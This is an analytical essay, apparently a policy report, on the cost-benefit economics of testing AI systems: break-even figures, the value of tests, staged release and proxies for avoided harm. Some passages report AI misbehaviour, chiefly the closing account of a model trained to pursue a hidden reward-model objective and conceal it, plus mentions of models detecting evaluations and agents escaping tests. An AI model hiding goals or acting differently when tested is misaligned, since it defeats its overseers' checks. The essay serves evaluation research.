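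*Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, another paper by Mueller and Stewart (2014), assumes instead that the older measures remove 50% of the risk and the new spending 45%. It concludes that for the new spending to be worth its cost, 1,667 attacks like the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010 would have to be in prospect each year, and the new spending would have to stop about two a day. This implies a loss of about $100 million per attack, whereas their other paper puts the loss from the same attack at about $500 million. With the higher figure, the number of attacks needed falls by a factor of five, to 333. Neither number is plausible, so the new spending is still not worth its cost.

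Mueller and Stewart think some security spending is worth its cost. The Los Angeles police, for example, cost $1.3 billion a year. If saving a life is worth $7 million, the force would have to save about 185 lives a year to break even. The city has about 300 homicides a year and a similar number of traffic deaths, and Mueller and Stewart think both figures could easily be much higher without the police. They also think stronger cockpit doors on aircraft are worth their cost.

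### When attackers adapt

Terrorists and criminals, unlike storms, respond to security. Some give up, so counting only foiled attacks understates the value of the security. Mueller and Stewart cite a RAND review of a US government risk tool that "assumes no attack can be deterred". Such a tool leaves out the benefit of deterrence.

Others choose a different target or method. Let s be the share of blocked attackers who switch, and k the harm they then do as a fraction of the harm they would have done originally. The share of the risk that the system really removes is

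net r = r × (1 − s × k)

Suppose shared tests and the resulting safeguards block 40% of the harm that criminals would have done with the tested AI models. That would pass the 30% threshold in the first example if none of the blocked criminals switched to an untested model. If 60% of them switch and do just as much harm, the net share of harm prevented is only 16%. If the untested model is less capable and they do half as much harm, the net share is 28%, still slightly too low. If they do a quarter as much, it is 34%, which passes the threshold.

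The benefit of testing for misuse therefore depends partly on how far untested models lag behind tested ones. If they catch up within a year, the tests mostly delay misuse. The delay may still be valuable if, for example, software companies use it to fix weaknesses that criminals would have exploited. A developer that looks only at its own records will see misuse fall and may not notice that the criminals have switched to other models.

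Adaptation also makes past attacks a poorer guide to p. Mueller and Stewart saw little evidence that terrorists were becoming more destructive and treated the attacks of 2001 as an exception. A similar assumption would be much harder to defend for AI misuse, because new models can quickly give criminals new abilities. If models can tell when they are being tested, r would also be smaller than the test results suggest.

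### When the calculation settles the question

Break-even analysis can settle whether a programme is worth its cost when every credible set of figures leads to the same answer. Suppose people agree that the expected loss is between $100 million and $1 billion a year. A $5 million programme would have to remove at most 5% of the risk to break even, which a competent assessor might well achieve. A $2 billion programme would have to remove at least 200%, so it would cost more than it saved even if it eliminated the risk entirely.

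The $300 million system falls between these cases. Two people might agree that it would remove 40% of the risk of a $50 billion loss. Rearranging the formula shows that it pays if

p > $300 million / (0.4 × $50 billion) = 1.5%

If one of them thinks the annual probability is 2% and the other thinks it is 0.2%, they will reach opposite verdicts. They can't use the calculation to settle who is right, but it does show that they disagree about this probability. Better evidence about the quality of the tests wouldn't persuade the sceptic, who would reject even perfect tests at that price.

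They may still agree on a cheaper system. A $20 million system that removed 25% of the risk would break even at a probability of 0.16%, so both should prefer it to nothing. If neither can defend any figure for p, however, the calculation only lists the conditions under which a system would be worth its cost.

A system that passes the break-even test may still not be the best use of the money. Mueller and Stewart cite an expert panel's estimate that $2 billion spent on immunisation and nutrition could save more than 1.5 million lives. At that rate, $300 million would save about 225,000 lives.

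### Choosing a large enough loss

Supporters can make almost any system pass by choosing a large enough L. Suppose a nearly useless system costs $300 million a year and removes only 0.1% of a risk with an annual probability of 0.2%. It is still worth its cost if the loss is above $150 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces in a year. Someone worried about human extinction could easily name a larger figure. If the loss were ten times as large, the same argument would justify spending ten times as much, even if the tests were no better.

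In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) argue that officials have justified security spending with worst cases in this way. They quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier, who points out that such reasoning can support either side. A nuclear power station might melt down, but without it a country might run short of power and descend into anarchy. An opponent of AI testing could similarly claim that a delayed model would have discovered a medicine that saved millions of people.

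They also describe a scoring system in which the Department of Homeland Security gave potential targets up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two scores. A target that nobody was expected to attack could score 80 and 0, which would rank it above a target that scored 55 and 20. Multiplying the scores, as the break-even formula does, would avoid this.

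Multiplying the figures doesn't help if they describe different events. Mueller and Stewart argue that people who think nuclear terrorism is likely should spend money on tracking nuclear material and catching smugglers, because most of the $75 billion pays for measures that would do little against an atomic bomb. The reduction, which they assume is 50% for ordinary attacks, may be close to zero for a nuclear one.

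For AI too, each loss needs its own probability and its own estimate of how much the tests would help. Suppose a $50 billion cyberattack and a $1 trillion disaster in which people lose control of an AI system each have a 0.2% chance of happening in a given year. If hacking tests reduce the first risk by 40% and the second by only 1%, the benefits are worth $40 million and $20 million a year, or $60 million in total. Applying the 40% reduction to the $1 trillion disaster would wrongly give a benefit of $800 million a year.

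Opponents can cheat in the other direction by leaving out part of the loss. Of the $200 billion that Mueller and Stewart use for the attacks of September 2001, only about $50 billion covers deaths and physical damage, and most of the rest is lost economic activity. An analyst who counted only the $50 billion would require security spending to prevent four times as many attacks. To guard against both kinds of manipulation, officials could choose the scenarios before they calculate the results, and publish the required share for small losses as well as large ones.

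## What if nobody knows how likely the harm is?

In a break-even analysis, two people who put the annual risk of a disaster at 2% and 0.2% can reach opposite verdicts on the same testing system. They may still agree that a particular test is worth running if its result could change what they do. Without that possibility, even a perfect test would be a waste of money.

### A release decision

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow the release of a new AI system. In invented units, releasing a safe system gains 8, releasing a dangerous one loses 100, and withholding either gives 0. Let d be the probability that the system is dangerous, given what the developer's own tests have found. Releasing it without another test is worth, on average,

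8(1 − d) − 100d = 8 − 108d

This is positive if d is below 8/108, or about 7.4%. Without more information, the regulator should allow the release if d is below that figure and refuse it if d is above.

Now suppose an assessor offers a test that catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. If the regulator releases only a system that passes, the average result is

0.9 × 8(1 − d) − 0.2 × 100d = 7.2 − 27.2d

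The value of the test is the difference between this and the best result the regulator could get without it.

| Probability of danger | Best choice without the test | Average result without the test | Average result with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | 7.46 | 7.46 | 0 |
| 3% | Release | 4.76 | 6.38 | 1.62 |
| 5% | Release | 2.60 | 5.84 | 3.24 |
| 10% | Withhold | 0 | 4.48 | 4.48 |
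| 20% | Withhold | 0 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 30% | Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving aside its cost, the test is useful if the probability of danger is between about 1% and 26%. Outside that range, the regulator should ignore the result. At 0.5%, a failed test raises the probability of danger only to about 4%, still low enough for release. At 30%, a pass lowers it only to about 9%, still too high for release.

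At 5%, the test's value comes from avoided harm. Without the test, the regulator would have released the system, so the test prevents an average loss of 4 (0.05 × 0.8 × 100). It also blocks some safe systems, an average loss of 0.76, so its net value is 3.24.

Without the test, the regulator would have withheld the system at 10%, so there was no harm to avoid. All the test's value comes from allowing releases that would not otherwise have happened. It lets through 90% of safe systems, for an average gain of 6.48, and misses 20% of dangerous ones, for an average loss of 2, so it is worth 4.48 overall. Judging it by avoided harm alone would favour abolishing it, because it raises the expected harm from 0 to 2.

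Suppose one person thinks the probability of danger is 3% and another thinks it is 20%. Without a test, the first would release the system and the second would not. But the test is worth more than 1.6 to each of them, so both should be willing to pay 1.5 for it. A higher price would narrow the range of probabilities at which the test is worth buying. At a price of 2, that range is about 3.5% to 19%.

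These results depend on knowing how accurate the test is. Suppose the regulator believes the test catches 80% of dangerous systems, but it catches only 20%. At a 10% probability of danger, releasing the systems that pass would lose 1.52 on average, so the regulator would have done better to withhold everything. Planting known flaws is one way to find out how many an assessor misses.

A test is also useful only if the person or organization making the decision is willing to act on the result. Suppose the developer decides whether to release the system and would bear only 10 of the 100 in losses. It would release the system unless the probability of danger exceeded 8/18, or about 44%. If that probability starts at 5%, a failed test raises it to about 30%, so the developer would release the system anyway. The test is therefore worth nothing when this developer decides, compared with 3.24 when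 the regulator does.

### Risk and uncertainty

A range from 1% to 26% doesn't help someone who thinks no probability is defensible. In *The Real World of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein uses the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, people can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. Under uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but not the probabilities. Sunstein adds a third situation, ignorance, in which they can do neither.

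Drug regulators mostly deal with risks they can estimate. They know that many drugs strain the liver, they can measure the damage, and trials usually include enough patients to estimate how often it happens. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that AI regulators have much less information. They may not even have thought of the worst outcomes. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had a similar weakness, because they didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

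The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and call it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the passage.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, accept that a global catastrophe has no track record but think people can use other evidence, such as near misses, statistical models and trends in technology. They also note that an estimate often doesn't need to be accurate, as long as the risk is above some low value. In the release example, a regulator who was confident only that the danger was between 2% and 25% would know enough to choose the test.

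Even such a loose range may be hard to defend for AI. Shulman and Thornley rely largely on surveys and the judgement of individual researchers, and acknowledge that answers to one survey of machine learning researchers changed implausibly when the questions were slightly reworded. That is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

### Planning for the worst case

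Some decision rules don't need probabilities. Under the maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The table shows the average results in the release example when the system is safe and when it is dangerous.

| Option | If the system is safe | If the system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release without the test | 8 | −100 |
| Release only if it passes | 7.2 | −20 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

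A regulator who follows maximin withholds the system, because 0 is better than −20 or −100. Even if the test caught 99% of dangerous systems, a dangerous system would still cause an average loss of 1, so the regulator would still withhold every system rather than use the test. Maximin is therefore a poor argument for AI testing, although it appeals to some of the people who worry most about AI.

As Schneier pointed out about nuclear power, worst cases can support either side. If withholding the system could lead to a loss of 120, however unlikely, the same regulator would have to release it untested. Carpenter and Ezell argue that regulators shouldn't automatically adopt the strictest possible rule because they can imagine the end of the world, and should also consider how people would respond to the danger.

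A softer version, called α-maxmin, gives a weight of α to the worst result and 1 − α to the best. Releasing the system untested then scores 8 − 108α, and releasing it only if it passes scores 7.2 − 27.2α. These are the same formulas as before, with α in place of d, so in this example a regulator who chooses a weight of 10% acts like one who believes that the probability of danger is 10%. The regulator doesn't have to claim that the weight is a fact about the world, but someone still has to choose it.

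Another approach, robust decision making, is to look for an option that does reasonably well in many different scenarios. The test does well by this standard. If the system is certain to be safe, using the test adds only 0.8 to the loss compared with releasing the system immediately. If the system is dangerous, the test cuts the average loss from 100 to 20. But someone must still decide which scenarios to include.

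### Precaution and the cost of delay

The precautionary principle has a weak form and a strong one. Under the weak form, a lack of full proof is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Most people would accept this, but it leaves open how much protection to provide. Under the strong form, nobody should do something potentially dangerous until they have shown that it is safe. This rule is clear, but nobody can prove that a general-purpose AI system is safe in every possible use.

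Delaying useful AI can also cause serious harm. If a system would help doctors save 120,000 lives a year, each month of delay would mean 10,000 more deaths. A strict precautionary rule would forbid both the release, because it might cause a disaster, and the delay, because it might let people die.

In 2024, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. Jones (2025) recounts in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that, to his surprise, fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced death rates. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online extension of his model, adds the growth that would happen without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. Delay loses only the difference between progress with and without the new system, so less is lost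 if existing tools can do much of the same work.

As with break-even analysis, supporters can justify almost any precaution by naming a large enough loss, even if its probability is tiny. Counting future generations makes this especially easy. Suppose a measure reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. If extinction would prevent the lives of a quadrillion future people, the measure saves a million lives on average. At $10 million per life, that would justify spending $10 trillion. Shulman and Thornley say this kind of argument "overshoots", because it would have governments impose extreme costs on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. They argue that democratic governments can't base policy on this kind of reasoning.

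Their alternative is to count only people alive now. With eight billion people, the same one-in-a-billion reduction saves eight lives on average, which would justify spending $80 million. Counting this way removes most of the problem, but a one-in-a-billion figure could still be made up.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* proposes guidance that would require US agencies to consider unlikely catastrophes, but only when credible scientific evidence, not "pure conjecture", supports them. Agencies would also have to say openly when they couldn't estimate the probability, rather than invent a figure. The evidence requirement seems sensible, though it could exclude a new danger that nobody has had time to study.

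### Keeping options open

A developer can usually switch off an AI system that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) for anyone to download. Waiting before an irreversible step like this can be very valuable, even when taking the step now looks worthwhile.

In the release example, suppose the probability of danger is 5%. Releasing the system now is worth 2.6 on average. If the regulator waits a year, it will learn for certain whether the system is dangerous, but the gain from a safe release will fall from 8 to 6. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 6 = 5.7, more than twice as much as releasing now.

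If the regulator could withdraw the system at the first sign of trouble, a dangerous release might lose 10 instead of 100. Releasing now would then be worth 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 10 = 7.1, which is better than waiting. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) describes how economists have found the same pattern in more detailed models. Acemoglu and Lensman found reasons to delay adoption when people learn about the risk of disaster simply as time passes. Gans found that people should sometimes adopt AI faster if using it teaches them about its harms and they can reverse course.

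Waiting doesn't help if the regulator learns nothing in the meantime. Releasing the system after a year would then be worth only 0.7, because the danger would be the same and the benefit smaller. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, since patients may die while waiting and a careful developer may permanently lose its lead to a careless one. The case for a pause is therefore much stronger if somebody uses the time to run tests.

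### Limited release before full release

A regulator can learn from a release and still limit the damage by keeping it small at first. Guerreiro and colleagues study this in a two-period model with one developer. Each user of the AI system adds to a harm that falls on the whole population, but nobody knows how large that harm is. The developer bears little or none of it and tends to be more optimistic about it than the regulator.

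They find that the best policy has two stages. If the benefits to users exceed the harm the regulator expects, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise, it limits the number of users in the first period. In the second period, it uses what it has learned to decide whether to allow a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

The right number of users for the trial depends on how quickly people learn from it. Let N be the population and κ the number of users needed to be sure of learning something useful. With fewer users, the chance of learning is (users/κ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1, so each extra user adds less than the one before. Let Λ be the expected later gain per person from learning, divided by the net harm expected from each trial user. The best number of users is

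κ × (α × Λ × N/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ. Suppose N is 100 million, κ is 10 million, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.1. The regulator should then allow 2.5 million users, which gives a 50% chance of learning something useful. If the expected harm from each trial user were twice as large, Λ would be 0.05, and the regulator should allow only 625,000 users, which gives a 25% chance.

Taxing harm, which economists often prefer to limiting an activity directly, works badly here because the regulator and the developer disagree about the danger. Suppose a release would earn the developer 4 and might cause harm of 100. The regulator puts the probability of harm at 5%, and the developer puts it at 1%. If the developer has to pay for any harm, it expects to pay 1, so it releases the system even though the regulator expects harm of 5.

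A tax set in advance could correct this, but the regulator would need to know what the developer believes to get the right number of trial users. Developers would have a reason to exaggerate their worries, because pessimists would pay a lower tax.

A regulator that limits the number of users doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs. A developer that is more optimistic than the regulator will want at least as many users as the regulator allows, so it will go exactly up to the limit, however optimistic it is. The limit also works when a developer couldn't afford to pay for a large disaster.

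This is a useful result, but the regulator still needs beliefs of its own, and Guerreiro and colleagues judge the policy by those beliefs. If the regulator greatly overestimates the danger, it will block useful systems. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and its conclusions come from a model, not from evidence about real regulators.

The two-stage policy also works only if the regulator can reverse the release. If it can't, the best policy in the model is to either allow the release or forbid it, because later information can't change the decision. A small trial of an AI model with published weights therefore offers little protection, since the first few users could copy the weights for everyone else.

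Harm may not grow steadily with the number of users either. One criminal among the first thousand users could do more damage than the next million. A developer can reduce this danger by choosing its first users carefully. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave limited access to its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as a real case of the behaviour they describe. But such users are unlikely to reveal what criminals would do with a model. Outside assessors could help by deliberately trying to misuse it.

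Carpenter and Ezell describe other difficulties with making approval depend on tests. A model can be dangerous before any release, because thieves might steal it during development. After approval, other companies can modify it in ways that change its risks. Regulators may also fail to get the information they were promised. One study looked at new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2008 and found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. A regulator that allowed an AI system a limited release would need the power to end that release if the developer didn't hand over the results.

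### How much spending could a catastrophe justify?

Jones asks how much of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, then face a single risk of extinction. He counts only the lives of people already alive. His main assumptions are as follows.

| Assumption | Main value | Range in the simulations |
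|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no safety spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The figure of 180 comes from dividing $10 million, a value US agencies commonly use for a life, by average consumption of about $56,000 a year. At that value, someone would pay $100,000, more than the average American produces in a year, to avoid a 1% risk of death. With his main values, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the ten years. If the risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, the share falls to 8.3%.

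Nobody knows the right values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP. But Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that the best level was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was negligible or the spending would have done too little good. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, which is over 1,000 times the cost of the hypothetical $300 million testing system in the last section.

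The calculation shows that a society can have reason to spend a lot on preventing a disaster even if it doesn't expect one or care about distant generations. It is much weaker evidence about how well the spending would work. With Jones's other main values unchanged, his equation puts the best level of spending at zero if a year's entire GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk, or if the initial risk is below about 0.24%. No experiment or historical record shows which side of these thresholds the real figures are on.

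The estimate also covers all safety spending, including research on making AI systems behave as intended. Someone who accepts the 15.8% would still need a reason to spend any of it on shared testing.

Shulman and Thornley calculate a similar level of risk in a different way. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a total of about 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They assume that a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, which gives each American about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years. AI accounts for only part of that chance. Because the inputs are one person's estimates, the similarity to Jones's 1% doesn't confirm either figure.

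### Does evidence have to come first?

Some politicians and researchers want stronger evidence of danger before governments restrict AI. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued the same year that governments should hold evidence of risk to a high standard before adopting policies that are hard to reverse.

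Casper and colleagues reply that some of this evidence will never appear unless governments require it, because developers choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents could be used against them in court. AI companies also pay for much of the research on AI. Harms that are easy to measure get more attention than others.

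They therefore distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a particular use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register powerful models, report incidents or undergo independent risk assessments. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. They list 15 process measures. In February 2025, they compared six countries and the European Union and found that none fully required independent risk assessments, though China, South Korea and the EU partly did.

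The release example supports their basic point. At a 5% probability of danger, the evidence favours release, but the test is still worth 3.24. An official who refused to require a test until somebody showed that the system was probably dangerous would miss that benefit and might never find out whether it was dangerous.

The two sides partly agree, since Bommasani's group also called for testing, incident reporting and monitoring, though it didn't say what regulators should do about them. Casper and colleagues criticise five members of the group for leaving out their ties to AI companies. They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's attempts to delay regulation. These are reasons to check the group's claims carefully, but they don't show that asking for strong evidence before a ban is wrong.

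A harder objection is that the argument of Casper and colleagues could justify any data collection. There is always more to learn, so a government could demand every message a developer's staff had ever sent and call it a search for evidence. Casper and colleagues respond to two related complaints. They say process measures are usually much less burdensome than bans, and that large developers have already promised some of what the measures require. They also say that if the information leads to stricter rules later, it will be because the evidence persuaded policymakers.

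Neither reply sets a limit. "Process regulation" covers both registering a model, which may take a few hours, and an independent assessment, which can cost millions of dollars, delay a release and give thieves another way in. Information can also be misused, so it matters who holds it and what they may do with it.

The value of information is a better limit. Before demanding data, officials should be able to name a decision the data might change and explain which results would change it. A demand for an independent test of a model's hacking ability could meet this standard, since a bad result might lead the regulator to restrict access. The demand for every staff message would probably fail it, because officials couldn't say which decision most of the messages would affect. A narrower request for messages about a known incident might meet it.

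This limit would be too strict if officials applied it to everything, because the most useful discovery may be one that nobody expected. An incident register, for example, might reveal a kind of failure that no regulator had thought to ask about. Governments can therefore collect some information without a specific decision in mind, provided it is cheap to supply and the requirement expires unless they renew it. A developer might spend $20,000 a year on incident reports under such a rule, but a $5 million audit should need a stronger justification than the chance of an unexpected finding.

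## What can be measured in place of avoided harm?

The decisions that a test changes leave records, as do budgets, test runs and repairs. Any of these could serve as a proxy for avoided harm, but some track it much more closely than others.

### What a good proxy requires

Medical researchers often can't wait years to see whether a treatment saves lives, so they measure something that changes sooner. But a treatment can improve that measure and still increase deaths. In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared several of these drugs with a placebo. Two of the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them died more often than those given the placebo.

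A good proxy for avoided harm has to meet three conditions. The infrastructure must change the proxy, the proxy must predict harm, and the infrastructure must affect harm mainly through the proxy. The two heart drugs failed the last condition because they also harmed patients in ways that a count of irregular heartbeats didn't show.

The same idea can be written as a sum:

avoided harm = (change in the proxy × harm prevented per unit of change) + effects by other routes

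In a hypothetical example, shared testing leads developers to repair 10 more serious flaws a year than they otherwise would, and each repair prevents $4 million of harm on average. Using the number of extra repairs as a proxy for avoided harm gives an estimated benefit of $40 million. But if customers trust tested models too much and their carelessness causes $15 million of harm, the true benefit is $25 million, even though the number of extra repairs is still 10.

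The "10 more" figure still depends on a counterfactual, though an easier one than before. If a developer finishes its own tests and records the results before the assessor starts, those results show roughly what it would have known without outside help.

### From money spent to near misses

Spending is the easiest measure to count and the one least directly connected to avoided harm. It shows that a system has resources, and a very small budget can rule out large claims about the system's work, since three employees can't examine ten developers in depth. But a doubled budget may buy better tests or just the same tests at a higher price.

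The number of tests run is slightly more useful, especially if assessors break it down by model and type of danger, because this shows the gaps in testing. The total alone is misleading because a thousand runs of one test count the same as one run each of a thousand tests. Repeating a test does have some value, since a model's answers can vary between runs. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put each question to an OpenAI model three times under the same conditions, and in some conditions the answers were inconsistent for up to 21% of questions.

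Flaws found come next, and they are easy to misread, because

flaws found = flaws present × share of them that the assessor finds

An assessor may find more flaws because it has improved or because the models have become worse. If it finds 20 flaws one year and 30 the next, the models may have had the same 40 flaws in both years, with the assessor finding 50% of them in the first year and 75% in the second. Or the assessor may have found 50% in both years, while the number of flaws rose from 40 to 60.

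Some apparent results also come from faulty tests. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model may fail because the task is ambiguous or the test setup is broken, not because it lacks the ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, describes OpenAI's agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, whose creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into by the intended method. A model that fails those tasks may still be a very capable hacker.

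The number of flaws fixed is a closer measure of avoided harm than the number found, because people's exposure to a flaw can't fall until somebody acts on it. The count can still mislead if developers fix many trivial flaws and leave a serious one open. A repair may also be too narrow. If a developer blocks all 20 attacks that an assessor reported, but 12 of 20 new variations still work, the repair mostly covers the reported attacks and the underlying flaw remains. Assessors can check for this by retesting with attacks the developer hasn't seen.

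One measure is the decisions that a system changes, including repairs, delayed releases and restrictions on access. The best evidence on whether evaluations change such decisions is discouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports published by governments, academics and evaluation organisations since March 2023. Of their 1,120 findings, 211 described a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of those met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

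The 86% is based on public evidence, so the share of findings that developers ignored could be much smaller. A developer that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the assessor, would count as not responding. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, also co-wrote the argument for process regulation described earlier, so he isn't neutral, but anyone can check the counts against the public record.

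Developers can also give an assessor too much credit. A company that has already decided to delay a model for commercial reasons may prefer to say it listened to outside experts. To guard against this, the developer could write down its release plan before it sees the results.

Near misses are dangerous events that caused little or no harm because of luck or a late safeguard. They are closer to harm than anything else on the list. They also happen more often than catastrophes, so trends should appear sooner, and they can draw attention to a danger before it causes greater harm. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot", although that attack did compromise another company's systems.

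Near misses are counted only if somebody reports them. If the true number fell from 100 a year to 60 while a new rule raised the share reported from 20% to 60%, reports would rise from 20 to 36, and a country that had become safer would appear more dangerous. Google at first chose not to disclose Gemini's intrusions, which shows that even serious events can go uncounted. Near misses of one kind may also be a poor guide to other dangers. For example, a fall in the number of agents that escape from hacking tests is almost no evidence about the risk from biological weapons.

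### When a measure becomes a target

Any of these measures can become less reliable once people have a reason to improve the number itself, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that AI makes this problem especially hard to avoid, and point to direct evidence that advanced models can recognize when they are being evaluated and detect the evaluation's purpose.

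A measure can degrade even when nobody cheats. Suppose a model has 100 equally harmful behaviours, a public test covers 20 of them, and the developer has time to repair 20. If the developer ignores the test when choosing what to repair, about four of its repairs will be among the tested behaviours. Failures on the test then fall by about 20%, and the true danger falls by 20%. If a regulator starts approving models based on the test and the developer repairs exactly the 20 tested behaviours, failures on the test fall by 100%, but the true danger still falls by only 20%.

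In this example, the developer does as much good as before, and the only harm is that the measure becomes less reliable. If the behaviours on the test were less harmful than those left off it, the target would also make people less safe.

Assessors respond to targets too. An assessor paid for each flaw it reports can report a single flaw as five, or spend its time on shallow flaws that are quick to find. A target for the number of flaws fixed would encourage it to report problems that developers can easily repair.

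Secret questions that change regularly make a test harder to game. A second measure also helps if nobody's approval or pay depends on it. If a model's pass rate rises from 80% to 99% on the official test but stays at 80% on a similar private test, most of the improvement isn't real.

### Planting known flaws

A seeded-fault test measures how well an assessor finds flaws. Someone else plants flaws in models, safety documents or activity logs, and the assessor looks for them without knowing where they are. The share it finds estimates the missing term in the earlier equation, so it can show whether a rise in flaws found comes from better testing or worse models.

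A test with few planted flaws gives a very uncertain estimate of an assessor's detection rate. An assessor that finds 8 of 10 flaws has an estimated rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. An assessor with a true rate of 44% would find eight or more only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 97% would find eight or fewer about as rarely. The interval narrows slowly as the number of planted flaws grows.

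| Planted flaws found | Estimated detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |

Ten planted flaws per assessor are too few to rank assessors. If two equally good assessors are tested on ten flaws each and find 13 of the 20 between them, there is a 35% chance that one finds at least three more than the other. A government that withdrew an assessor's accreditation for finding five flaws when its competitor found eight could easily be punishing bad luck.

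But a small test can be enough for some decisions. In the earlier release example, if a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, releasing the systems that pass is better than withholding everything as long as the test catches more than about 35% of dangerous ones. The whole range for 8 out of 10 is above that threshold.

Planted flaws can also help estimate how many real ones remain. An assessor that finds 80% of planted flaws and 12 real ones has probably missed about three real ones, because 12 / 0.8 = 15. If its true detection rate is only 44%, there are about 27 real flaws and it has missed about 15.

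Where planting flaws is impractical, two assessors can examine the same system separately. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second assessor found half of the flaws that the first found, so it may have found half of all the flaws, which would make about 20. Together they found 16, so about four would remain undetected. The estimate will be too low if both assessors tend to miss the same flaws.

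All these calculations assume that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. People usually plant flaws they have already thought of, and the worst real flaw may be one that nobody has imagined. If assessors' income depends on the results, they may also learn to tell planted flaws from real ones.

The test needs some clean systems too, because an assessor that failed every system would find every planted flaw. If 50 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, a test that catches 80% of them will correctly fail 40. If it also fails 10% of the safe systems, it raises 95 false alarms, and about 30% of the systems it fails are dangerous. If it fails 30% of the safe systems, that share drops to about 12%. An assessor that wrongly fails none of ten clean systems could still have a false alarm rate as high as 31%.

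### Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a seeded-fault test that researchers at Anthropic ran on a language model. They deliberately trained the model to pursue a hidden objective of giving the answers it expected a reward model (a system that scores answers during training) to rate highly, even if those answers were worse for users.

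The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about supposed biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to avoid revealing this. Four teams, who didn't know the model's objective, investigated it for worrying behaviour and the causes of that behaviour.

All three teams with access to the model's weights and training data identified the objective. They searched the training data, studied the model's internal workings and tried to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not.

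This fits the case for deeper access, but four teams and one planted flaw are weak evidence. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, the team with the least access would still have a 25% chance of being the one that failed. Teams in such an exercise also know there is probably something to find, which real assessors don't.

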